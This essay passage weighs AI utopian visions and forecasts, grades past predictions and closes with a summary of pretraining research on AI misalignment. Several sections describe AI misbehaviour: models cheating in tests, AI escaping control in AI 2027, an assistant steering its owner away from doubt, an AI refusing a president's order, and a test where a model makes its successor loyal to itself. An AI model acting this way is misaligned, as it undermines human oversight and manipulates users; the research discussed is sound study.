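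| Yearly growth in advanced economies | About 2% | 5% in 2050 | *Plan A*: about 70% a year worldwide in the 2030s |
| Average life satisfaction worldwide, from 0 to 10 | 5.44 | About 5.5–5.6 in 2040 | Nearly all: people live much better |

The experts expect AI to help a great deal. Their median forecast for the three diseases is 1.65 million deaths a year if progress is slow and half a million if it is rapid. But Amodei expects medicine to have defeated these diseases decades earlier. Many panellists doubted that new drugs would do the most to reduce deaths in the near term, because people die of these diseases where they are poor and health systems are weak.

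The panel also expects the gains to be uneven. In the median forecast, growth in advanced economies more than doubles, while growth in developing economies stays close to the 6% they averaged in the 2000s. Some panellists argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and prevent poor countries from developing through manufacturing as others have. The median forecast doesn't show how uncertain the panellists were, however. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050.

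The result for life satisfaction is the most awkward one for utopian writers. The panellists noted that the world average had hardly moved through a financial crisis, a pandemic and a period of inflation. That may be partly because people who compare their lives with their neighbours' will give the same score after everyone's life improves, even if nobody would want to go back.

Panels depend on their members' judgement, which has been too cautious about AI capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and finds that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.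 Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. LEAP's experts were closer, but their median forecast was still only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Sometimes events nearly reach a panel's forecast before the panel has finished answering. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the work takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

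Among experts in the same survey who assume that AGI will come this century, the median date is 2050. Given the record of past forecasts, that may well be too late. The record is much weaker evidence about the forecasts for growth and disease, because those outcomes depend on investment, hospitals and politics as well as on AI. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they have been right.

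Readers also need to check what a panel was asked. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats a widely quoted LEAP result, that the average expert sees a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. Every panellist could answer 23% and still be nearly certain that most of the panel would not choose it. The institute has since corrected its wording, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

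AI may soon make forecasting panels much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by so little that chance could easily explain the difference. However, the comparison used ordinary questions rather than the conditional ones that scenarios mostly need.

### Signposts for Altman's 2030s

Readers can test a scenario for 2040 while the result is still useful by choosing *signposts* in advance. A signpost is an observable event that would raise or lower confidence in the scenario. Choosing signposts in advance matters because almost any news can seem to support a scenario once it has happened.

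*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), for example, tests eight predictions from a 2024 essay against events. The essay was written by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. The scorecard finds three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

A good signpost is an event that is much more likely if the scenario is coming true than if it isn't. Suppose a reader gives Altman's abundance a 30% chance, and thinks some event has a 60% chance of happening by 2029 if abundance is on its way and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the event happens, the reader's confidence in abundance should rise to 56%. If it doesn't, it should fall to 18%. Fast growth in OpenAI's revenue would be a poor signpost, since it could happen whether AI was leading to general abundance or only replacing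 office workers.

The following set covers four things that the scenario in "The Gentle Singularity" depends on. The thresholds are judgements, and another reader might reasonably choose different ones, as long as they do so before 2029.

| What the scenario needs | What to check at the end of 2029 | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that build robots | Share of the work in a commercial humanoid robot factory that robots do | More than half | Less than a tenth |
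| Abundant energy | Price of electricity for US industry, after inflation, compared with 2026 | At least 20% lower | Higher |
| Alignment before wide release | Cheating by the newest leading models in tests they cannot recognise as tests | Under 1 run in 10,000 | 1 run in 100 or more |
| Access that is not too concentrated | Independent companies whose best model is at most six months behind the leader | Ten or more | Three or fewer |

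Results between the two thresholds should change a reader's mind only a little. Unlike the other rows, the third first requires somebody to invent tests that models can't recognise. If nobody has done so by 2029, that should lower confidence too.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes made a utopian forecast that can soon be checked. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that people would work only about fifteen hours a week, mostly out of habit.

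Keynes's forecast for growth was about right. Output per person in both Britain and the United States is already within the range he predicted. Reaching that range takes only 1.4–2.1% growth a year, but he made the prediction at the start of the Great Depression, when many people thought progress was over. He had also assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The forecast held even though the Second World War followed and the world's population roughly quadrupled.

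The fifteen-hour week has not arrived. American employees still average about 34 hours. Economists have proposed several explanations, with different implications for AI.

One is that hourly pay rose as workers became more productive, so an afternoon off cost them more in lost wages. People who earn $50 an hour can afford more leisure than people who earn $10, but they also give up five times as much pay for each hour of it.

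Another explanation is that people wanted more things. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from the desire to feel superior to others, which he thought might have no limit. A family that could live at the 1930 standard on fifteen hours' pay a week may still work forty hours to outbid other families for a house near a good school.

The gains were also unequal, and people whose pay has barely risen cannot afford to cut their hours. This is only part of the explanation, since well-paid Americans tend to work longer than badly paid ones. Some well-paid people presumably like their jobs or the status that comes with them.

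Laws and customs matter as well. Germans work roughly a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, although they are nearly as rich, and it seems unlikely that they simply want less. Unions, taxes and rules about holidays probably account for much of the difference. Yet no rich country is close to a fifteen-hour week, so institutions can't be the whole explanation.

Finally, people took a good deal of their leisure as long education and retirement, which weekly hours do not show. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year from age 22 to 62, and dies at 82, averages about 24 hours a week over those 60 years. This leisure has brought Keynes's society closer than the length of the working week suggests.

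The Keynes case does not show that people will always find work to do. The wage explanation depends on machines making human labour more valuable. In *Plan A*, AI makes most human labour nearly worthless, so people would not be giving up a high wage by staying at home. The rivalry explanation applies much better. It suggests that people with enormous dividends might still feel short of money, which fits the panel's forecast for life satisfaction.

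### How the recent forecasts are doing

Recent authors have made claims with much nearer dates, and some are now due.

| Claim | Made in | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: systems that can work out novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | June 2025 | Right |
| Altman: robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027 | June 2025 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | October 2024 | Not in full |
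| *AI 2027*: 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | April 2025 | Too high; the best score was 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: AI automates much coding by early 2026 | April 2025 | Right, according to its authors |
| *AI 2027*: China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | April 2025 | Apparently wrong |
| *AI 2027*: the top AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | April 2025 | Too low; Anthropic was at about $65 billion |

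Altman's prediction about insights was a good one. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which almost nobody had foreseen. Altman's prediction about robots is too vague to be proved wrong. Machines already move boxes in warehouses, and he wrote only that the new robots "may" arrive. The prediction would have been more useful if he had specified a task, such as cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen, and a success rate.

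Amodei's claim is hard to grade because he gave an earliest date and added that powerful AI could take much longer. Parts of his definition have come true, most clearly in mathematics, but it also requires a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. In an update after *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project still placed in the future the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If that group does not think AI has fully mastered programming, it is hard to argue that AI has mastered every other job done at a computer. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen.

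*AI 2027* has been checked against events the most thoroughly, though by the people who wrote it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later update puts the pace at 70–90%. At 75%, the progress that the scenario predicts for one year would take 16 months.

Some of that rise may come from the method. The newer estimate leaves out old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which the scenario had done badly. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, so the choice of average changed the result about as much as five months of new data did. The scenario had also given 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, not as the year by which AGI was more likely than not to arrive, so a slower pace counts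 against it less than its title suggests.

Their worst numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, which has not changed in the survey used to measure it. They also expected the leading company's security to withstand criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by now, but they judge that Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached that level. The scenario's most important claims, about AI that rapidly improves itself and then escapes control, are for dates that have not yet arrived.

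### Which claims come true?

In these records, the writers were best at predicting what machines would be able to do and how much money the machines would make, and when they were wrong about those things they were often too cautious. They were worse at predicting how governments, companies and ordinary people would respond. Keynes foresaw the wealth but not what people would do with it, and *AI 2027* foresaw coding agents but expected China to react faster than it did. This is a reason to trust Altman more on cheap intelligence than on its wide distribution, and *Plan A* more on the AI of the 2030s than on the treaty of 2029.

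However, the pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, and people do not remember forecasts at random. If a thousand economists had guessed at the next century in 1930, some would have been right about growth by luck, and later writers would quote those. People also remember spectacular failures but forget dull forecasts that were roughly right.

Scorecards can have this bias built in. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" predictions about AI. By August it had settled five of the twelve, and only one had come true. That was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Even if the five were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true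 success rate of anything from about 1% to 70%.

It is better to grade everything a forecaster predicted. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions and marks them the following year. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. The record is complete, but the report sets its own questions, and anyone can raise their score by predicting easier things. A fairer comparison would give many forecasters the same questions, as LEAP does. No such record exists for utopian writers, who rarely put a date and a number on the parts of their societies that matter most.

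## Is it wise to write visions of an ideal society?

Readers can test a vision of an ideal society only if someone writes it down, but some critics think writing it down is a mistake. Their oldest argument is that people who are sure they know the ideal society will use force to reach it.

### Blueprints and force

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against plans to rebuild society all at once. Because people disagree about the ideal society, such a plan needs a powerful central government to impose it. The rebuilding takes decades and hurts many people. To finish it, the planners have to ignore many complaints, including those that would have shown that the plan was failing. Even planners who listened would learn little, because when everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage.

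*Plan A* would face this last difficulty. Suppose Americans are much lonelier in 2036 than in 2030. In those six years most of them have lost their jobs, started living on a dividend and got used to AI that is better company than their neighbours. A government that wanted to help would not know which change to reverse, and could not easily reverse any of them.

Popper recommended *piecemeal engineering*, in which a government picks an urgent evil, reforms one institution and watches what happens. He did not object to a blueprint for something like unemployment insurance. He thought people agree more easily about what is intolerable than about what is ideal, so this kind of reform needs less force.

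In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky doubts that utopias are especially dangerous. He points out that plenty of people hold strong views about how others should live today, and that many are happy to let those ends justify the means. This is a fair reply to the worry about violence, but it doesn't address Popper's argument about learning. A country that has spent 20 years rebuilding itself may have no old institutions left to return to if the plan fails, while voters can repeal a bad law after the next election.

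A better reply is that describing a society is different from imposing one. Popper's planners could use force to carry out their plans, which Amodei and Bostrom can't do by writing. The danger grows when an author also has power, as the head of a large AI company does, or when a government adopts the vision as its programme.

Popper's method of piecemeal reform would also be hard to use if AI changed everything at once, even if nobody had planned the change. Reformers need time after each step to see what it did, and they wouldn't have that time if medicine made 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade. But this is a reason to slow the change down, which is a much more modest proposal than designing an ideal society.

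### Why described utopias put readers off

Karnofsky complains that almost nobody wants to live in utopias. He collected descriptions from existing writings, added some of his own, and paid several hundred people online to rate them. Every description averaged below 4 out of 5.

Karnofsky thinks describing a utopia makes it sound unappealing. A world without conflict sounds dull. A specific picture of daily life sounds homogeneous, since any one way of living appeals to only a small part of the population. A world very different from today's sounds alien, because people value things about their present lives that they could not easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and music. Each feature sounds like an improvement, yet Karnofsky imagines fake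 smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He is put off further when he learns that the community raises children communally and frowns on saying thank you.

An author can avoid this by staying abstract. The description that did best in Karnofsky's survey promised that everyone could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. The one built around government did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left. But Karnofsky finds abstract utopias hard to picture, and so not very compelling either. That is a problem for Amodei, who wants to give people something to fight for.

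Readers' dislike of a utopia is weak evidence against the society it describes. Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, though he thinks today's world is much better than theirs. He is probably right, but the same argument could defend any society, including one that people are right to find horrifying. Readers who dislike a utopia should therefore try to say what is missing from it. For example, a reader who dislikes Mia's life of perfect entertainment can say that it lacks effort and usefulness, and an author can respond to that.

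### Does a vision make the future look settled?

Critics have a more specific complaint about visions from AI companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology's "prophets" of pushing a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. If people believe this, they will argue about how to live with superintelligence rather than whether anyone should build it, which would benefit a company that hopes to sell it.

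Amodei partly agrees with the complaint. He dislikes how some company leaders talk about the future like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Yet he also writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. He says he usually talks about risks because the benefits will mostly come anyway, so talking about them changes little. Inevitability is therefore a premise of his argument, but he supports it only by pointing to powerful market forces. Governments have restrained market forces before, for instance when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

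Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports the same fatalism in San Francisco. Someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that superintelligence was now unstoppable and that he saw no future for humanity except rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. This was not his preference, but he feared extinction more. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would get to consent to it.

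Her essay is also evidence that visions can open a question to debate. She considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of what handing control to AI would involve, and its published details allow her to make specific objections. By early December 2026 the dispute had reached Amodei, who denied that he or Anthropic supports such a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writings and his colleagues' statements suggest otherwise. Whichever of them is right, Williams could make this argument only because Amodei had put his views in writing.

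A vision can also make a future look less inevitable. *Plan A*, for example, describes at least two alternatives to racing ahead: a ten-year delay and an indefinite halt.

### What happens if nobody describes a goal?

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the main argument for having some positive vision. Companies are racing to build superintelligence, he writes, and almost nobody has asked what should happen if they succeed. Without a vision, market competition and rivalry between countries will determine the outcome, and there is little reason to think it will be close to the best possible one.

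A goal for society helps most when two good things conflict. MacAskill asks whether society should accelerate AI, to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone with no view about where society should head can list the drawbacks of each option but has trouble weighing them.

Visions also give people something to compare proposals with. According to Astral Codex Ten, one of Kokotajlo's reasons for publishing *Plan A* was to set a minimum standard for them to meet. When a politician proposes retraining workers or banning data centres, a voter can ask where the politician expects things to end up and whether that is as good as *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project hopes critics will compare its plan with the best existing alternative rather than with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody makes hard choices.

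The comparison is fair only if the rivals are equally detailed. A long scenario gives readers more to criticise than a slogan does, so the slogan may look better. Or readers may prefer the detailed plan simply because it is the only one that seems thought through. Larsen would therefore like to see many competing scenarios, some that predict and some that recommend. That would also partly answer O'Sullivan's complaint, since no single company's vision would look like the only option.

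### Alternatives to a finished utopia

Several writers want a direction without a blueprint. They disagree about how far ahead a society should look.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposes *protopia*, which he describes in *The Inevitable* (2016) as a state in which things are slightly better today than they were yesterday. Small gains compound, so if life improved by 1% a year on some agreed measure, it would be about 2.7 times as good after a century. A protopian society would deal with its most pressing problems, check whether the remedies worked, and expect them to create new problems. It would not try to agree on a final goal. MacAskill treats protopia as essentially a newer name for Popper's piecemeal engineering.

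Robert Nozick ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a proposal for many utopias at once. People are so different, he argues, that no single community could be best for all of them. Society should therefore let people found communities, join others that accept them, and leave. The state would protect individual rights and enforce contracts. Within those limits, one town could ban AI from its schools while another let it run everything, so people who disagree about AI would not have to share a way of life.

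The right to leave means little to someone whom no other community will accept, or who cannot afford to start again. A large dividend would help with the cost of moving and starting again. The framework also needs some common rules, because a community that builds a dangerous superintelligence endangers every other community.

MacAskill's own proposal, from 2026, is *viatopia*, a state of society that is well placed to reach a near-best future, though not itself ideal. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education keeps options open. He is less certain than a utopian would be about what the best society looks like, since past generations were confident about perfect societies that now look dreadful.

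He models the content of viatopia on John Rawls's *primary goods*, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a whole society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also adds conditions that help a society choose its direction well. People should keep many futures possible and be able to reflect on their values, and public debate should favour better arguments. He offers the list only as an illustration.

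These goods are less neutral than they look. A dictator would find scientific knowledge and the ability to coordinate very useful. A community that believes it already has the truth might see an invitation to reflect on its values as a threat. MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, which is hard to reconcile with keeping many futures possible. If its institutions turned out to be bad, their stability would make them hard to correct, and Popper's objection would apply again.

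The most recent proposal comes from Stephen Cave, who with Dihal surveyed hopes and fears about intelligent machines. His essay for the DeepMind Institute, *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI. He draws on the disasters of the twentieth century and calls his position a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. He looks to AGI to help establish the conditions for human flourishing, which puts him close to MacAskill. But Cave puts more emphasis on societies openly debating visions of utopia, while MacAskill would rather they put off choosing a final destination.

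To make the proposals easier to tell apart, the last column below applies each one to a concrete question: who should own resources in space.

| Position | What a society would do | How it might handle ownership of space |
|---|---|---|
| Protopia | Fix urgent problems one at a time | Settle disputes as they arise |
| Nozick's framework | Let people form communities and guarantee the right to leave | Let groups claim territory, with a way out for everyone in it |
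| Viatopia | Build up widely useful goods and delay irreversible choices | Sign a temporary agreement and renegotiate it later |
| Cave's utopianism | Debate which changes it wants from AI, with humility about the answer | Discuss what space is for before dividing it |

### Does viatopia differ from protopia in practice?

A reader of MacAskill's essay asks for examples where viatopians and protopians would act differently, since protopians also want prosperity, science and peace.

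The choice between fast and slow AI is a poor example. About 60 million people die each year. If faster AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 100 million more deaths. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 1.25 percentage points. A protopian can do this calculation as well as a viatopian, because anyone would consider being killed by AI within a few years an urgent problem.

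Protopians and viatopians differ over decisions that hurt nobody for a long time but are hard to undo. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary, though there is no present emergency that requires either. If two countries were quarrelling over the asteroids, a protopian would welcome any treaty that ended the quarrel, while a viatopian would also want to know when the treaty expired.

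In 1945, the founders of the United Nations gave five countries a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto. This solved an urgent problem, since the great powers might not have joined without the veto. The UN Charter provided for a possible conference to review the arrangement after about ten years, but the conference never took place, and the same five seats still carry the veto. A viatopian would have wanted the veto to lapse unless members renewed it. But the great powers might have refused to join on those terms, so keeping options open can prevent a society from reaching an agreement it needs now.

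So viatopia does recommend something different, though less often than its name suggests. Its practical content is mostly a warning about permanence.

### A share of the galaxies for everyone

*Plan A*'s epilogue gives each person an equal share, about a ten-billionth, of the resources that humanity can ever reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so each person would get about two. Owners can do largely as they please, but the rules forbid slavery and torture.

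This is Nozick's framework on a cosmic scale. Communities that want to live differently, such as a monastery and a colony of chess players, could each have a few hundred billion stars. The framework avoids one of Popper's objections because no central planner decides how everyone must live.

*Plan A*'s future does badly on equality if people can sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the distribution of wealth before AGI would become permanent property rights over the cosmos. Its author would be grateful for the future as a whole, placing it between the 95th and 99th percentile of expected outcomes, but refuses to accept this part as a default. A reader of the plan thinks large purchases are unlikely, because there wouldn't be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority's shares.

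How much of the universe billionaires could buy depends on how poor the sellers are. If a billion people would each sell their share for $10,000, today's billionaires could together buy a tenth of everything for $10 trillion, which is less than they own. If nobody sold for under $1 million, the same shares would cost at least $1,000 trillion. Paying people outside America a dividend before they receive their galaxies could therefore affect who owns the universe. A simpler safeguard would be to let people lease their shares for a century but never sell them.

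The division might also never happen. In *On Owning Galaxies*, a participant accepts that property rights may not survive superintelligence, because misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything and AI aligned with the moral good might redistribute all wealth. But the participant thinks AI may well keep following its developer's written specification, as it does now, in which case existing property could matter a great deal.

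The harshest objection to the scheme comes from a critic who fears that if China's government controlled a share of space proportional to its population, a dictator could hold power over as many as 10⁵² future people living there.

Nozick would answer that people must be free to leave. But a ship from the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to bring refugees here, even at nearly the speed of light. Because the universe is expanding, many galaxies that people could settle would eventually be out of each other's reach. For people to have a real chance to leave, part of every galaxy would have to be outside its owner's control, with somebody there strong enough to protect it.

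By MacAskill's standard, the main problem with dividing the cosmos is doing it so early. The decision would be about as permanent as any could be, and the first generation able to make it would be choosing for everyone who came later.

### "Keep me faithful"

Readers of *Plan A* argued at length about *value lock-in*, a state in which one set of values prevails for a very long time and nobody can revise it. Equal shares would not remove this danger. Lock-in could happen to a whole civilisation, or separately on each owner's share.

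The argument began when one reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. A defender of the plan answered that the obvious alternative is an all-out war of ideas over the future. Religious wars used to be common, and agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most other arrangements. The defender also doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogmas for more than a few hundred or a few thousand years.

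Another participant asked why they wouldn't, since a believer could tell an obedient AI assistant "keep me faithful" and it would do so competently for ever. The defender expected few people to do this, because it takes an odd combination of religious orthodoxy and long-term thinking about AI. The participant replied that among billions of believers somebody would try it, others would follow to show that they were just as devout, and nobody would need to think strategically.

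A simple calculation supports the participant's view. Suppose that in each generation 1% of the people still open to change lock in their beliefs, their descendants inherit the lock-in, and nobody ever gets out. After 100 generations, 63% of the population is locked in (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 300 generations, 95% is. But if 1% of the locked-in population also got out in each generation, the locked-in share would settle at half. Whether people can leave a commitment therefore matters much more than how many want to make one.

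Exit rights, such as the right to emigrate, help only people who want to leave. The assistant is meant to keep its owner from ever wanting to, and it does so by steering every conversation away from doubt. Exit rights would do more for children who have not yet made the promise. Nozick thought that children in his communities must somehow learn about the alternatives. A law could also make such commitments expire every ten years and require adults to spend a month without the assistant before renewing.

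This would interfere with how believers live and bring up their children, and parents have always tried to pass on their faith. Somebody would have to decide where teaching ends and brainwashing begins. The defender admits that a rule against brainwashing is harder to define than one against slavery, and suggests requiring people to understand what they are giving up before they commit permanently.

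Several participants preferred to rely on *extrapolated preferences*, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for superintelligent AI. One participant described a mild form of the idea, in which people are promised a warning whenever they would certainly later wish they had been warned.

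The defender raised a common worry about stronger forms, which is that a version of someone who had thought for a thousand years might seem like a stranger, and many people would not want to take orders from it. One remedy is to ask what that future self would do to help the present one, and to act only where many different imagined futures agree.

Even this probably wouldn't persuade the believer. A woman might ask her AI to protect her faith because a version of her that had read every argument for and against it might have lost it, and she wants to avoid losing it that way. She would see that extrapolated self as fallen, not wiser, because she rejects the authority that extrapolation gives to long reflection. People are also sometimes right to bind their future selves, as an alcoholic does by asking a friend to hide the whisky. Extrapolation might help a court tell when they are right,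 but it cannot be neutral between someone who trusts reflection and someone who doesn't.

### What readers have done with utopias

Authors can't control what their readers do. Bellamy's readers founded clubs, and *Looking Backward* also set off a boomlet of utopian books, according to Jonathan Esty's *Why utopias still matter* in Engelsberg Ideas. He counts about 200 between 1887 and 1895, although that period begins a year before the novel came out. In tsarist Russia, the autonomous communes in Nikolay Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) inspired anarchists, socialists and democrats. Lenin, who admired the novel, reused its title for a pamphlet in 1902 and later founded a state that did not tolerate any of these groups if they opposed him.

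Popper's supporters could cite Russia as evidence that utopian visions lead to violence. But Bellamy's readers, whose hopes were as sweeping as those of the Russian revolutionaries, lived in a country where reformers could win elections, and they mostly gave lectures and supported candidates. The institutions that readers live under seem to affect what they do at least as much as the boldness of the vision.

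Recent scenarios have found readers quickly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vance, but that doesn't show that it influenced them. *AI 2027* warns against a race with China, but a politician who reads that China is close behind could take the wrong lesson and decide to race harder.

*Plan A* may be less suited to politicians. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader wonders who such scenarios are for, and writes that politicians don't know or care about acausal trade, the theory that parties who can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other. The AI Futures Project had a similar worry when it moved the part about galaxies to an epilogue.

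Visions of the future may influence policy less directly, by shaping what people think AI policy is about. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifesto-like works from three camps, including people who fear extinction and people who want AI development to speed up, and considers how each vision affects governance priorities. Those who fear extinction, for example, push for alignment research and global containment. Comparing three texts can show how such visions work as arguments, but not how much any of them influenced a government.

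### What AI systems learn from stories about AI

Published scenarios also become training data for language models, which Popper never considered. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then teach it to behave as an assistant in post-training. If most of the text about AI describes machines that deceive and seize power, a model might learn that AIs behave this way.

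In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by pretraining four versions of a small language model that differed mainly in their training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

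The team then gave each model thousands of situations drawn from writing about AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. In one situation, from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in one group of questions but not those in the other, so the team could test whether the models applied what they had learned to new kinds of situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

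| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, and much of it remained after post-training. When the post-trained models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples lowered average performance on seven ability tests by at most four percentage points. Most of the benefit also appeared when the team added them only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer would not have to restart pretraining.

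The bad examples had much less effect. They made no difference in situations they didn't cover, and after post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues found that some other ways of adding bad examples did lasting damage.

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model's choices had become close to random. The models are also tiny by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

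The amount of text matters as well. The documents made up one per cent of pretraining, or 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A 100,000-word book has about 130,000 tokens, so this was equivalent to roughly 38,000 books, with thousands of documents for each situation. One author's utopia would be a negligible share of that text unless a developer repeated it or wrote many more like it.

Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on Claude, which makes it more plausible that such stories matter for real products. But the experiments used older models and stories that developers had selected for training, so the result is weak evidence of what a model learns from a novel that happens to be in its internet training data.

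Neither study is a reason to stop writing warnings. Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, and it leaves the warnings available to the people who need them.

The documents that helped showed an AI facing a temptation and explained why it resisted, so not every happy scenario would help. Amodei's essay describes cured diseases but hardly ever shows an AI making a choice. *Plan A* shows one when the AI that controls the missiles refuses a president's order. A developer who wanted models to accept human correction might hesitate to train them on that scene, even though *Plan A* presents the refusal as one of the safeguards of a good society.
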